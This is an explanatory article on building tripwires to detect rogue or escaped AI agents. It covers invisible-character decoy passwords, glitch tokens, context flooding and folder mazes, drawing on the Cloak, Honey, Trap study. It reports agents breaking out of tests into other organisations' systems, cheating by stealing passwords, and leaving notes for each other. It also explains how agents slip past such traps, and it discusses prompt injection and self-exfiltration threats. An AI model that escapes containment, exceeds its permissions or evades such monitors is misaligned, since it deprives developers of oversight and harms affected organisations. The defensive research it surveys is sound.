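# Weaknesses of language-model agents as tripwires against rogue AI

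## What a text-parsing agent is, and what a tripwire has to do

A text-parsing agent is a program in which a language model reads text, chooses an action, and reads the result as more text. Coding assistants work this way, and so do the programs that security testers use to probe networks for vulnerabilities. Ordinary software called the harness runs the model's tools, trims their output and controls the loop. Because the agent receives its information as text, it makes some mistakes that a person at the same terminal would not make. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) turns a collection of those mistakes into traps for attackers' agents.

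A developer might also want such traps to detect when one of its own agents does something serious that nobody authorised. Used this way, a tripwire is something placed in advance that raises an alarm when a rogue agent touches it, and may also halt the agent. In the summer of 2026, several agents got out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with what the models can do. Most of the evidence on traps, though, comes from people defending a network against somebody else's agent, so it only partly applies to a developer's own.

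### One cycle of an agent

An agent might be asked to find out why last night's backup failed. The model writes a command that prints the newest log file, and the harness runs it. So far, the result is the same as if an engineer had typed the command.

The log may run to thousands of lines, so the harness shortens it. Some harnesses keep only the beginning and the end. Others have a second copy of the model write a summary. The engineer would scroll through the log or search for the word "error", and would know that the rest was still there. The model gets only the shortened version, sometimes with a marker where text was removed.

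Next, a tokenizer splits the remaining text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The engineer sees the shapes the terminal draws, while the tokenizer works from the underlying character codes, including codes for characters the terminal does not draw. A person and a model can therefore receive different text from the same file.

The model then reads the new tokens in a single sequence with everything earlier: the standing instructions, the task, its own previous commands, and the previous tool output, which means any text that a command, file, web page or service returned. Given the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ), picks one, appends it, and repeats until it has written a complete command. Markers in the sequence separate the operator's text from tool output, and training teaches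 the model to treat them differently, but both pass through the same calculation. An engineer who found a line in a backup log asking her to delete the backups would wonder who had put it there. A model may flag the line as suspicious, or it may obey. Text in tool output that a model obeys as if it were an instruction is called prompt injection.

The engineer can also open a file with an awkward name by typing two letters and pressing Tab, and the terminal fills in the rest. The model has to reproduce the name token by token, and an unusual character in the middle can cause it to get the name wrong.

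Then the harness runs the new command and the cycle starts again. A long job takes many cycles. The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that the agent that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Each cycle adds text, but the context window, which is all the text a model can take into account at one time, has a limit. For two models from 2024, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the limits were 128,000 and two million tokens. When the window fills up, the harness drops or compresses the oldest text. A long, cluttered prompt may confuse the model well before the window is full. The usual remedy, which Newport describes in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, is to give each step to a fresh loop with its own short prompt, which sends only its result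 back to the main loop.

This trimming and summarising may remove a planted sentence, in which case the trap has no effect. It may also keep the sentence as a bare fact, with no record of the dubious file it came from. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues often saw this second outcome. A false claim about security, placed somewhere it made no sense, such as in the code of a web page, stayed in the agent's notes and affected every later step.

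### Rogue and escaped agents

A rogue agent here means one that takes serious actions its developer or operator did not authorise. It need not be malicious, so this definition differs slightly from ordinary usage. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objected in Scientific American to calling the Hugging Face intruder rogue, since its operators had given it a goal and it cheated to reach it: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He may well be right about the motive, but a tripwire responds to what an agent touches, and an agent that steals a password to score well on a test touches the same things as one that steals it out of spite.

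*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody's system, as human hackers do. Breaking out means leaving the computer environment that was supposed to confine the agent, and an agent that has done this is called an escaped agent. The other two types, full escape and insider infiltration, closely resemble two threats in *Prioritizing threats for AI control* by Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems in check. One is self-exfiltration, in which a model steals its own weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and runs them on an outside server. The other is a rogue internal deployment, in which the model runs inside the company's own data centre with the safety measures switched off. Redwood Research thinks the internal deployment could be much worse, because the model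 might get far more computing power there and could interfere with the company's most important work.

Sourbut classes breaking in and breaking out as having already happened, and full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and then into another company's systems. But an agent can break in without having broken out of anything. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, distinguishes the OpenAI case from three incidents at Anthropic, in which the test instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant that it did. Containment didn't fail in those incidents, so an alarm for containment failures would not have gone off, though a trap further along the agent's path might have.

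Where the agent runs also determines what its developer can observe. While it runs in the developer's harness, the developer has a transcript of every command. After a full escape, the agent runs in someone else's harness or its own, and the developer no longer gets a transcript. The only tripwires left are those on machines the agent happens to visit and any the developer built into the weights beforehand.

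### What a tripwire needs

For a tripwire to work, the rogue agent has to encounter it and react in a way that somebody can see. Honest agents and people have to leave it undisturbed. It also has to keep working well enough to be worth the trouble once its existence is known.

Meeting this requirement depends mostly on where the tripwire is placed. A fake password does nothing if it is in a folder the agent never opens, or on line 900 of a listing that the harness cuts at line 200. A developer has an advantage over the owner of an ordinary network, because the developer built the environment and should know its exits. In Miner's account of the OpenAI case, the test environment's only route out was an internal service that supplied software packages, which makes that service an obvious place for a tripwire.

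An agent can react strongly to a planted text without the defender finding out. If a planted note convinces the agent that a server holds nothing of interest, the agent moves on and the server is safer, but no alarm goes off. A decoy is a fake credential, file, service or machine that no honest task needs. Decoys are better at alerting the defender, because an attempt to log in with a fake password is recorded in a log that the defender controls. A honeypot, which is a decoy machine or service set up to attract and record intruders, has the same advantage.

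The requirement that honest users not set off the tripwire matters more for a developer than for a network owner. An attacker's agent has no legitimate reason to be on the network, so the owner loses nothing by confusing it. A developer's agent spends nearly all its time on legitimate work, among the same files where the tripwires would be placed. The false-alarm rate, the share of honest sessions that set off a tripwire, is therefore important. For example, Anthropic's review of its own tests covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Claude reached the systems of real organisations in six of them. A tripwire that misfired in one out of a thousand honest runs would have produced about 141 false alarms and at most six true ones.

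A trap may not stay secret, because a model can learn of it from its training data, a web search or another agent. According to Miner, the agents in the OpenAI case left notes for one another. But a trap can still hinder an agent that knows about it. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues warned an agent about their traps in its instructions, it fell for only about 1 percent of them, but it also avoided 94 percent of the harmless text it met. An attacker's agent that distrusts nearly everything will achieve little. It is less clear whether the same caution would seriously hamper a developer's own agent, since a rogue agent might need to do only one small unauthorised thing, using files it already knows to be real.

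A tripwire can be meant to detect an agent, tell it from a person, or stop it, and success at one of these aims implies little about the others. A login with a decoy password reveals an intruder but not whether it is a person or an agent. If the password contains an asymmetric character, which people and language models see or copy differently, the version entered indicates which of the two copied it. A sentence that triggers a model's safety training may stop the agent but leave the defender no sign of it.

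Stopping an agent can be enough for the owner of a network, but a developer should put detection first. If its agent quietly gives up halfway through a theft, the developer has avoided that theft, but the same weights are running in thousands of other sessions and nobody knows there is a problem to investigate. Telling agents from people matters when an alarm goes off on a system that employees also use, because a curious engineer could have set it off.

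### The design of "Cloak, Honey, Trap"

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, presented their study at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They knew of no earlier work that proposed defences against attack agents built on language models. They treat the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to its move first and the other responds. The defender starts with a network of machines and the set X of all the strings an intruder might read there, such as file names, file contents, web pages, log entries and the greeting a server sends to a new connection. The defender then plants crafted strings, or payloads, among them, which turns X into an altered set X′. The changes must not break anything or mislead legitimate users, so the payloads go into places such as web page comments, unused configuration fields and invented log entries.

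Then the agent moves, with no limit on the number of steps. At each step it either explores, which returns some part of X′, or exploits what it has found. Its goal is full administrative control of one machine. The defender succeeds by stopping the agent, by delaying it long enough for people to respond, or by obtaining definitive evidence that it is there and, if possible, that it is a language model. The defender knows nothing about the agent's design, and no human helps the agent if it gets stuck.

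The researchers used three existing attack programs as agents, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal. Each divides the work among a summariser that condenses tool output, a reasoner that updates a running file of notes and picks the next step, and an executor that writes the command. The three roles use the same weights, with different prompts and separate context windows. The researchers ran each program on four models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote 249 payloads and planted each in 17 kinds of place, which gave 4,233 test items. They had refined the payloads on GPT-4o, so the results on the other three models show how well the payloads transfer to models they were not tuned for.

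The payloads exploit seven weaknesses. The right-hand column below lists the aims for which the study's 15 techniques use each one.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Aims |
|---|---|---|
| Training bias | The model favours famous, textbook-like leads | Detect, delay, stop |
| Reliance on untrusted input | It takes logs, settings and file names at face value | Detect, delay, stop |
| Limited memory and context | Useful details get lost among useless ones | Delay, stop |
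| Search behaviour | It follows one lead to the very end before trying another | Detect, delay, stop |
| Hallucination | It invents files or passwords that do not exist | Stop |
| Special characters | Rare or invisible characters distort what it reads or copies | Detect, delay, stop |
| Alignment constraints | Planted text sets off its safety training, and it refuses to go on | Stop |

Three of the seven weaknesses (limited memory, hallucination and alignment constraints) serve only to slow or stop the agent, and just four of the 15 techniques aim at detection. That balance is sensible for someone guarding a network, but it leaves a developer who wants an alarm with few options. Combining techniques can partly fix this. The researchers point out that a defender can, for instance, monitor the files that lead an agent round in circles, so that a trap meant to waste time also reveals the agent.

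The study's defense success rate is the share of trials that another language model judged successful. For payloads that exploit a flaw in the model, success means that the agent showed the intended behaviour. For payloads that only misinform, it means that the false statement got into the agent's notes, although the paper's own example is stricter and counts a false claim once it makes the agent stop. A false statement in the notes is a reaction, but a defender could not see it from outside. In the tests of single techniques, the agent always read the planted text and received the complete output of its tools, with no harness trimming it. A rate of 60 percent in these tests therefore means 60 percent of the occasions on which the trap reached the model, and the chance of an alarm in practice could be much lower. The study tested the traps only against attack programs, so it did not measure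 how often an honest agent working on the same machines would have triggered them.

A developer would have one large advantage over the defender in this game, because the developer knows exactly which model and harness are involved and can test a tripwire on them as often as it likes before relying on it.

The four models tested date from 2024, and the programs around them were weak by today's standards. PentestGPT with GPT-4o made no progress on the two hardest of the study's 11 practice machines, even with no defences in place. The agent that entered Hugging Face in 2026 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and it chained several vulnerabilities together on the way. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that the seven weaknesses will probably persist in later models because they follow from how language models are built and trained, but they measured their success rates on models that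 have since been replaced.

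## Characters and tokens that a model reads differently from a person

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues built some of their traps from single characters and rare tokens. How these traps work depends on what happens to a file before it reaches the model and on how a screen displays it.

### From characters to tokens

A file is a row of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Nearly all software uses the Unicode standard for text. Unicode gives every character its own number, called a code point, written as U+ followed by digits in base 16. An encoding such as UTF-8 then turns each code point into one to four bytes. The letter A is U+0041 and takes one byte, and é is U+00E9 and takes two. The zero-width joiner, U+200D, takes three bytes and is invisible. It marks that the characters on either side should be joined when displayed, which some Indian scripts and many emoji need.

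Programs differ in which of these characters they show. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of the 235 code points that Unicode classes as control or format characters. The researchers opened each in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and found that 130 left no visible trace. They warn that some of these may show up in another browser or editor.

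The tokenizer works from the bytes. Most current models use byte pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program goes through a large collection of text, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, joins the pair into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers chose. An early step might join "i" and "n" into "in", and a later one "in" and "g" into "ing". The tokenizer then applies these steps as an ordered list of rules to any new text. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,144 tokens.

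One invisible character can change how a tokenizer splits a word. "Maple" may be a single token, but with a hidden character after the "a", the tokenizer can't join the two halves. The model instead receives "Ma", then the hidden character, which is rare in its training data, and then "ple". When the model later writes the word, the ordinary spelling is far more likely than the one with the hidden character, which is probably why models so often lose such characters when they copy text.

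### A decoy password, copied two ways

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues list two kinds of asymmetric characters. Some, such as backspace and escape, leave the text looking normal on a screen but change how a model reads it. Others, such as the soft hyphen and the left-to-right mark, change what a person sees on the screen but not how a model reads the text. This division isn't strict, because in the paper's own example of a file name containing a soft hyphen, the model gets the name wrong.

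A defender can use these characters just to hide information from a model. In one example, several backspaces follow a software version number. A person still sees the number, but the model reads the line as if someone had deleted the number.

To work as an alarm, an invisible character has to be in something the agent will use. Suppose a developer leaves a file of notes on a server with a login name and the password maple7731, and puts one invisible character between the letters and the digits. A person who opens the file sees nine characters, but if she copies the password and pastes it into a login prompt, she enters ten, including the invisible one. A model that writes out the password will often produce only the nine visible ones. Ordinary login services don't keep the passwords that people try, so the decoy login should lead to a honeypot that does. The number of characters in the logged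 password is then evidence of whether a person or a model read the file.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested this idea on a password from Bandit, a practice game in which the player logs in to a server with known credentials. A person opened the password in nano, a simple text editor, and copied it. The researchers gave the same text to the four models from their other tests and counted a detection whenever a model's version differed from the person's. They inserted each of 11 characters between 1 and 20 times at random places in the password. The detection rate varied with the character, and certain characters worked consistently on all four models.

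This shows that the models and a person using nano can end up with different passwords. It doesn't show how often two people would end up with the same one, because the researchers tried only one way for a person to copy. The number of insertions ranged from 1 to 20. Twenty hidden characters in a short password give a model many more chances to make a mistake than one does, but they also make the trap more obvious to an agent that inspects the bytes.

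A developer could repeat the test on its own model with little effort. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*, published the test data and estimated that a run takes two minutes of a person's time and two minutes of computing. The test compares passwords in the model's replies, so the developer would still have to check what its full agent, with its harness and tools, sends to a login prompt.

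### Hidden letters in a web address

The same paper describes a web address with an invisible ending. The visible part ends in "page_for", and four characters from a Unicode block of invisible copies of the ordinary alphabet follow it, spelling "_llm". A person sees and types the short address, while a model may request the long one, and the web server's log shows which page was requested. In another version, a delete character after the address makes the model join the next word of the sentence to it and request a page that doesn't exist.

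Ayzenshteyn and colleagues measured the password trap but not the address trap. Success with one is no evidence that the other works, because the password trap works when the model drops the invisible characters, whereas the address trap, with its hidden ending, works only when the model reads them as letters.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether somewhat newer models pick up hidden letters. Each of 30 trivia questions contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer, written either in the invisible alphabet or as zeros and ones represented by two zero-width characters. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 8,308 answers. Without tools or any hint that hidden text was present, they followed the instruction at most 1.1 percent of the time. When they could run Python code but had no hint, the rate was between 0 and 11 percent.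 With both the tool and an explanation, the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding reached 98 to 100 percent.

Following a hidden instruction is harder than copying four hidden letters, so these figures are not success rates for the address trap. They do suggest that a model usually overlooks such text when it has no reason to look for it. The encoding also made a large difference. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in the invisible alphabet but only 48 to 68 percent of those in zeros and ones. GPT-5.2 followed about 70 percent of the instructions in zeros and ones and almost none in the invisible alphabet. Graves suspects that the companies' tokenizers or training data explain the difference.

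A developer could choose the encoding that suits its own model. The hints are a bigger obstacle because they would have to go into the agent's instructions. A rogue agent would read them there too, and an escaped agent running in someone else's harness might not have those instructions.

### Glitch tokens

Some text, such as glitch tokens, causes trouble for a model even though a person can see all of it. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts when the token appears in the text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to vocabulary entries that appear too rarely in the training text to form stable embeddings.

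Such entries exist because designers build the vocabulary and train the model in separate steps. A username that appears thousands of times in a forum archive may get its own token, but if the company then leaves that forum out of the training text, the token will hardly ever appear in training. Byte pair encoding also leaves behind fragments of longer words. In the open model Qwen3.8-27B, Tang and colleagues found a glitch token that makes up most of the word "Infrastructure". The tokenizer creates this fragment as a step toward the full word and probably rarely uses it otherwise. Deleting the rule that creates it doesn't help, because the full word then splits into three pieces and the model fails on the split word instead.

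Rumbelow and Watkins discovered glitch tokens in GPT-3 in 2023, according to Vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, a documentation page for a model-analysis tool. The phenomenon became known as SolidGoldMagikarp, after one of the tokens. The simplest test is to ask the model to repeat a token. The model repeats an ordinary token unchanged but may replace a glitch token with an unrelated phrase. The public program garak, which scans models for weaknesses, includes this test with a list of the tokens found in 2023.

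Testing every token this way takes a long time, so researchers have looked for shortcuts:

- Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, noticed that the embeddings of glitch tokens tend to lie close together, and searched for clusters of them.
- Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, ran a small sample of tokens through the model, recorded its internal activity, and used a simple classifier to screen the rest of the vocabulary.
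- Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, looked for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next. Their measure is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. H is zero when the model is certain and highest when every token is equally likely. Gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change H, guide the search.

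All three methods need access to the model's internals. A developer has this access to its own model, so it could list the model's glitch tokens before planting any.

Outsiders can still learn something about closed models from open ones. OpenAI publishes the tokenizer for its open gpt-oss models, which has 201,088 tokens and, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, extends GPT-4o's. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) uses the open model's weights to draw conclusions about GPT-5's training data. One commenter objected that the size of an embedding is only a rough proxy because many factors affect it. Even so, a developer shouldn't count on its glitch tokens staying secret.

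Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used glitch tokens to stop an agent. They scanned the vocabularies of open models, had GPT-4o judge which tokens led to nonsense, and planted runs of 5 to 10 rare tokens in Bandit passwords. After reading them, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B repeated one syllable, gave long strings of gibberish as the password, or invented a puzzle for the reader to solve. The paper gives examples, all from open models, but no success rate.

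A breakdown like this can also alert a developer. Endless repetition is easy to spot in a transcript, and the honeypot's log will record an invented password if the agent tries it, even after a full escape. As a simple countermeasure, the researchers suggest that the software running the model halt it when its confidence in the next tokens drops sharply.

### Glitch tokens in the models of 2026

Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten open models, among them Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it, and count its characters, the three tasks used in their earlier *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026). Depending on the model, between 11.9 and 19.5 percent of the vocabulary caused a failure on at least one task. This is a broad definition of a glitch because it includes tokens that the models only miscounted. The models failed to repeat about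 7 to 10 percent of their tokens, which in Qwen3.8-27B was 16,884 tokens.

Their copying test is more useful to someone designing a tripwire. They sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and asked the models to copy text containing them exactly, which the models did correctly 39.5 percent of the time. This suggests that a decoy password could be made from glitch tokens, without any invisible characters. A person could copy or retype it correctly, a model would often get it wrong, and a harness that strips hidden characters would leave it unchanged. Nobody in these studies has tried such a password. They also capped answers at 64 tokens and turned off step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models, so an agent with time to check its work might do better.

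Filling a folder with glitch tokens might weaken the safety training of any agent that works there, including the developer's own honest agents. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, a judge model rated 23.4 percent of the results unsafe. After they repaired the tokens, the figure fell to 6.1 percent.

The evidence on the leading closed models is much weaker. Tang and colleagues say that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite forum posts, and the fault in Opus 5 seems to be different. Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, found that a few ordinary words and some punctuation, with no under-trained token, could make the model continue the user's message instead of answering it.

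Austin's Nerdy Things, a technology blog, followed this up in July 2026 with 1,369 calls to the model. When the whole message was punctuation that normally marks off part of a document, Opus 5 often wrote a complete story or essay, as if finishing somebody's file. Ten identical calls produced responses of between 17 and 4,867 tokens. The effect disappeared in all 24 trials that included a short instruction telling the model it was chatting with a user. A working agent normally has a task and much longer instructions, so this text would make a poor tripwire. One commenter on Hruss's post reported that the text had stopped working on Anthropic's chat site.

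### Where the effect fails

In the maple7731 example, the result depends on how the password gets from the file to the login prompt. The table is based on the assumption that the developer attributes a ten-character entry to a person and a nine-character entry to a model.

| Route | Characters that arrive | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A person copies and pastes | 10 | Person (right) |
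| A person retypes it from the screen | 9 | Model (wrong) |
| A model writes it out and drops the hidden character | 9 | Model (right) |
| A model writes it out exactly | 10 | Person (wrong) |
| An agent's script takes it straight from the file | 10 | Person (wrong) |
| The harness strips the hidden character before the model reads the file | 9 | Model (right) |

The honeypot raises an alarm in all six cases, because nobody should be using that password. The error is in the label. If it leads the developer to conclude that a curious employee was responsible, the developer may leave a rogue agent running.

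The biggest gap is probably that a capable agent with a terminal can write a one-command script that reads the password from the file and passes it to the login program, so the model never has to reproduce the characters. In Graves's tests, models that used the tool to follow hidden instructions typically wrote code to decode the characters. An agent that examines a file this way may notice something odd about the password before trying it.

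*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found that harnesses differ in whether they strip or replace invisible characters, escape codes and invalid bytes. Stripping leaves the password trap intact but ruins the address with the hidden ending. Some harnesses also mask anything that looks like a secret. Hermes Agent shows the model only the first six and last four characters of a key, with an ellipsis between them, whereas OpenCode and Claude Code mask nothing. If an agent tries to log in with the shortened key, the honeypot still goes off, and the form of the shortening can even help identify the harness. If the agent sees that the key is incomplete and moves on, no alarm goes off. A developer can check how its own harness behaves, but an escaped agent might use a different one.

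People also copy text in different ways. Someone who reads a password off one screen and types it into another machine will look like a model. If someone pastes the text at a terminal prompt instead, a backspace character in it may delete the letter before it. Screen readers, which read text aloud for blind users, might announce a hidden character, skip it or pause at it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues didn't test screen readers, so it is only a guess that blind employees would be mistaken for models more often than others.

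Finally, the alarm has to depend on one particular decoy, because ordinary files contain the same characters. Graves notes that removing every zero-width character would break Indian scripts and emoji. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues give the example of the Cyrillic "а", which looks like the Latin letter and appears in Russian usernames. Glitch tokens can also appear in product names, database fields and code. A developer that treated every burst of gibberish as a sign of a rogue agent would also investigate honest agents that had read a product name containing a glitch token.

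## Flooding the context and exploiting how agents search

Ordinary text can also be a trap if there is enough of it or it makes the agent repeat itself. Context flooding fills an agent's context window with useless text so that the agent slows down or loses track. Other traps exploit the order in which an agent explores, for example with folders nested hundreds deep. Most of these traps are meant to waste an attacker's time. A developer can use them as tripwires only if they also leave evidence the developer can see, such as an entry in a server log.

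### Why long input causes trouble

The harness sends the model the whole history at every step, so the model has to process everything the agent has read again each time. If a listing of L tokens stays in the history for n more steps, the model has to process L × n extra tokens.

Suppose an agent lists 2,000 files, each path takes 20 tokens, and the job continues for another 50 steps. The listing is 40,000 tokens long, and keeping it in the prompt for those steps adds 40,000 × 50 = 2,000,000 input tokens. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so the listing adds $8. Without it, the 50 steps would cost $1 if the rest of the prompt averaged 5,000 tokens. A harness that cuts the listing to 2,000 tokens reduces the $8 to 40 cents. Providers commonly charge less for text they have just processed, so the real bill may be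 lower.

Long input can also make the model's choices worse. To predict the next token, a model gives every earlier token a score for relevance and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. If the fact it needs has the score s and the other tokens have the scores rⱼ, the fact's share is

a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(rⱼ)).

If s = 12 and the context contains 30,000 irrelevant tokens that each score 0, the fact still gets 84 percent of the attention. One competing statement that also scores 12 reduces this to 46 percent, and five reduce it to 16 percent. A real model makes many such calculations in parallel with different scores, but the example shows why a few similar statements can do more harm than thousands of unrelated words.

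Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether small open models could recall a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" from a longer text. When the rest of the text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96 percent of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of similar statements, some of which gave a different code for the river, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent. On a general knowledge test, adding 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's score from 59 to 36 percent. These models are tiny, so the results are weak evidence about leading models, but they suggest that filler is most disruptive when it resembles what the agent is looking for.

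*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the context window is 90 to 95 percent full, most harnesses ask the model to summarise its work, then discard the history and have it continue from the summary. This is called compaction. Some harnesses also clear old tool output. One method that Salle and colleagues tested keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent output and replaces anything older with a short placeholder.

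*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) uses α for the fraction of the context window that the history must fill before compaction starts. With α = 0.9, three listings of 40,000 tokens would trigger compaction in a 128,000-token window, while a million-token window would take 23. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that discarded information is unavailable to the model in later steps. The agent can lose a useful clue this way, but compaction can also remove the text that flooded the context.

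### Flooding the agents of 2024

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues lured PentestGPT into running a command that lists every writable file on a machine. The command listed more than 2,000 files, and the later steps of the attack became 60 times slower. They attribute the slowdown to the listing staying in the agent's history. But they also write that PentestGPT keeps only the last five commands in its chat history, and they don't explain how the slowdown could outlast those five. They don't report how many trials they ran. The result is best read as an example of what an untrimmed listing can do.

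A second experiment tested the agent's judgement. PentestGPT keeps a written list of possible tasks and picks the next one from it. The researchers started with a list of about 700 tokens that contained an obviously good task, logging in to a server with verified credentials. They then added unimportant tasks, such as checking invented vulnerabilities and ports, and recorded which task the agent chose after each addition. The share of correct choices fell from 100 percent to around 20 percent once the list had grown by about 10,000 tokens, or some 60 tasks. The right task was still on the list, and the context window was far from full, since even the smallest among the four models held 128,000 tokens. Random picking would have found the right task less than 2 percent of the time, so the models had not lost track of it completely.

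This fits Liu's result, because each added task competed directly with the right one. A defender would notice a wrong choice only if it led the agent to a monitored machine or file.

### Following a path to the end

Depth-first search means following one path to its end before trying the next. A depth-first searcher looking for a document opens the first folder, then the first folder inside that one, and so on, whereas a person might glance into ten folders and then return to the most promising.

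Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave PentestGPT access to a file server with many ordinary folders and one named "private_docs", which contained a chain of 250 nested folders with tempting names. In 20 trials, the agent consistently went to the bottom. The researchers suspect that the model continues the pattern in its context, because after 50 steps down, the history contains 50 examples of going down.

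They also planted files that referred to one another in a circle. According to the first file, the credentials were in the second. The second gave a username and referred the reader to the third for the password, and the third referred back to the first. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo identified the loop but followed it again to "double check". In one case, PentestGPT running on GPT-4o began to invent hidden files after three cycles and hidden credentials after eight.

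The circle of three files is more useful to a developer than the flood. No legitimate task requires the files, so software can record each time someone opens one. A curious engineer might read each file once, for three reads in total, while an agent has made nine by the end of its third cycle. The engineer would therefore not set off an alarm triggered by the fourth read, but the agent would, well before it started inventing anything. If the agent tried an invented password on a monitored login service, that would also leave a trace.

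*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) extends the folder chain so that it has no end. It describes Mantis, a system that protects a machine with fake services. An agent that breaks into one of these services ends up on a file server, where Mantis generates new subfolders each time the agent enters a folder, with names such as "db_backups" and "root_certificates". Mantis can return thousands of subfolders in one listing, which also floods the agent's context.

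Agents found ways out of earlier versions of this trap. When Pasquini and colleagues filled the server with large files, the agent sometimes closed its connection to read a downloaded file and then moved on to another job. An agent with a full terminal could search the whole folder tree with one command instead of opening folders one by one. The researchers prevented this by returning an error for every command except those for listing and changing folders.

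Mantis trapped attacking agents in 143 of 150 runs, which used three attack programs running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers saw no agent turn back once inside the folders and concluded that the agents would continue indefinitely. But they ended each attack after 30 rounds, so they didn't test whether the agents would eventually stop. Mantis also included an injected instruction to keep searching in every folder listing, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the folders alone.

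The attacker's costs depended on the harness. They rose with the number of folders per listing, most steeply for PentestGPT, which included the results of recent actions in each prompt. AutoPenAgent, which summarised its history, cost less to run, and HackingBuddyGPT, which cut every prompt at a fixed length, was especially cheap. A developer's own harness probably trims output too, in which case flooding the context would barely slow its agents.

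### Mazes for web crawlers

Website owners have built similar mazes for crawlers, programs that download a page, follow its links and repeat. Many crawlers collect training text for language models, but they usually follow links by fixed rules rather than having a model read each page and decide where to go. The mazes therefore provide evidence about how to recognise automated exploration, but only weak evidence about how a language-model agent would behave.

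In January 2025, a pseudonymous programmer called Aaron B released Nepenthes, which generates random pages that link only to more such pages and deliberately loads them slowly. In 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, Aaron B reported millions of visits from crawlers but conceded that the maze wastes a crawler's resources only until the crawler finds a way to detect the loop. OpenAI's crawler has reportedly escaped it, according to a United Nations University blog post.

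Two months later, Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other people's websites, announced AI Labyrinth. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes how the system adds links that lead to AI-written pages on scientific topics. Only suspected crawlers receive these links, and ordinary visitors can't see them. Cloudflare records who follows them to improve its bot detection, reasoning that "No real human would go four links deep" into such a maze.

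Cloudflare's rule of thumb is sensible, but the company gave no measurements to support it. Cloudflare shows the links only to visitors who already look suspicious, so four clicks confirm a suspicion based partly on other evidence. The company also acknowledged that bots have learned to look for hidden links, and it planned to make the maze look more like the surrounding website.

Crawlers were still entering such mazes in 2026. For *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) built a website for a fictitious company with tens of billions of possible pages and let every crawler in. The site served a billion requests in five months, including about 248 million from Alibaba's Qwen crawler, 151 million from OpenAI's GPTBot and 63 million from Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The Qwen crawler identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser arriving from Google, but was given away by surges in its traffic exactly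 on the hour.

The same idea could work for a rogue agent that disguises where it comes from, but reaching a deep folder is weaker evidence of an agent than reaching a deep web page, because backup software, virus scanners and search tools routinely go through every folder. A developer would have to look for separate commands that open one level at a time, with a pause after each while the model reads the result.

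### What remains on current models

Several tests from 2026 suggest that input length alone reduces leading models' accuracy much less than it did in 2024. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning about networks described in long texts, GPT-5.6 Luna answered between 38 and 44 percent of the questions correctly at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71 to 60 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The type of filler, such as essays or computer code, had no clear effect.

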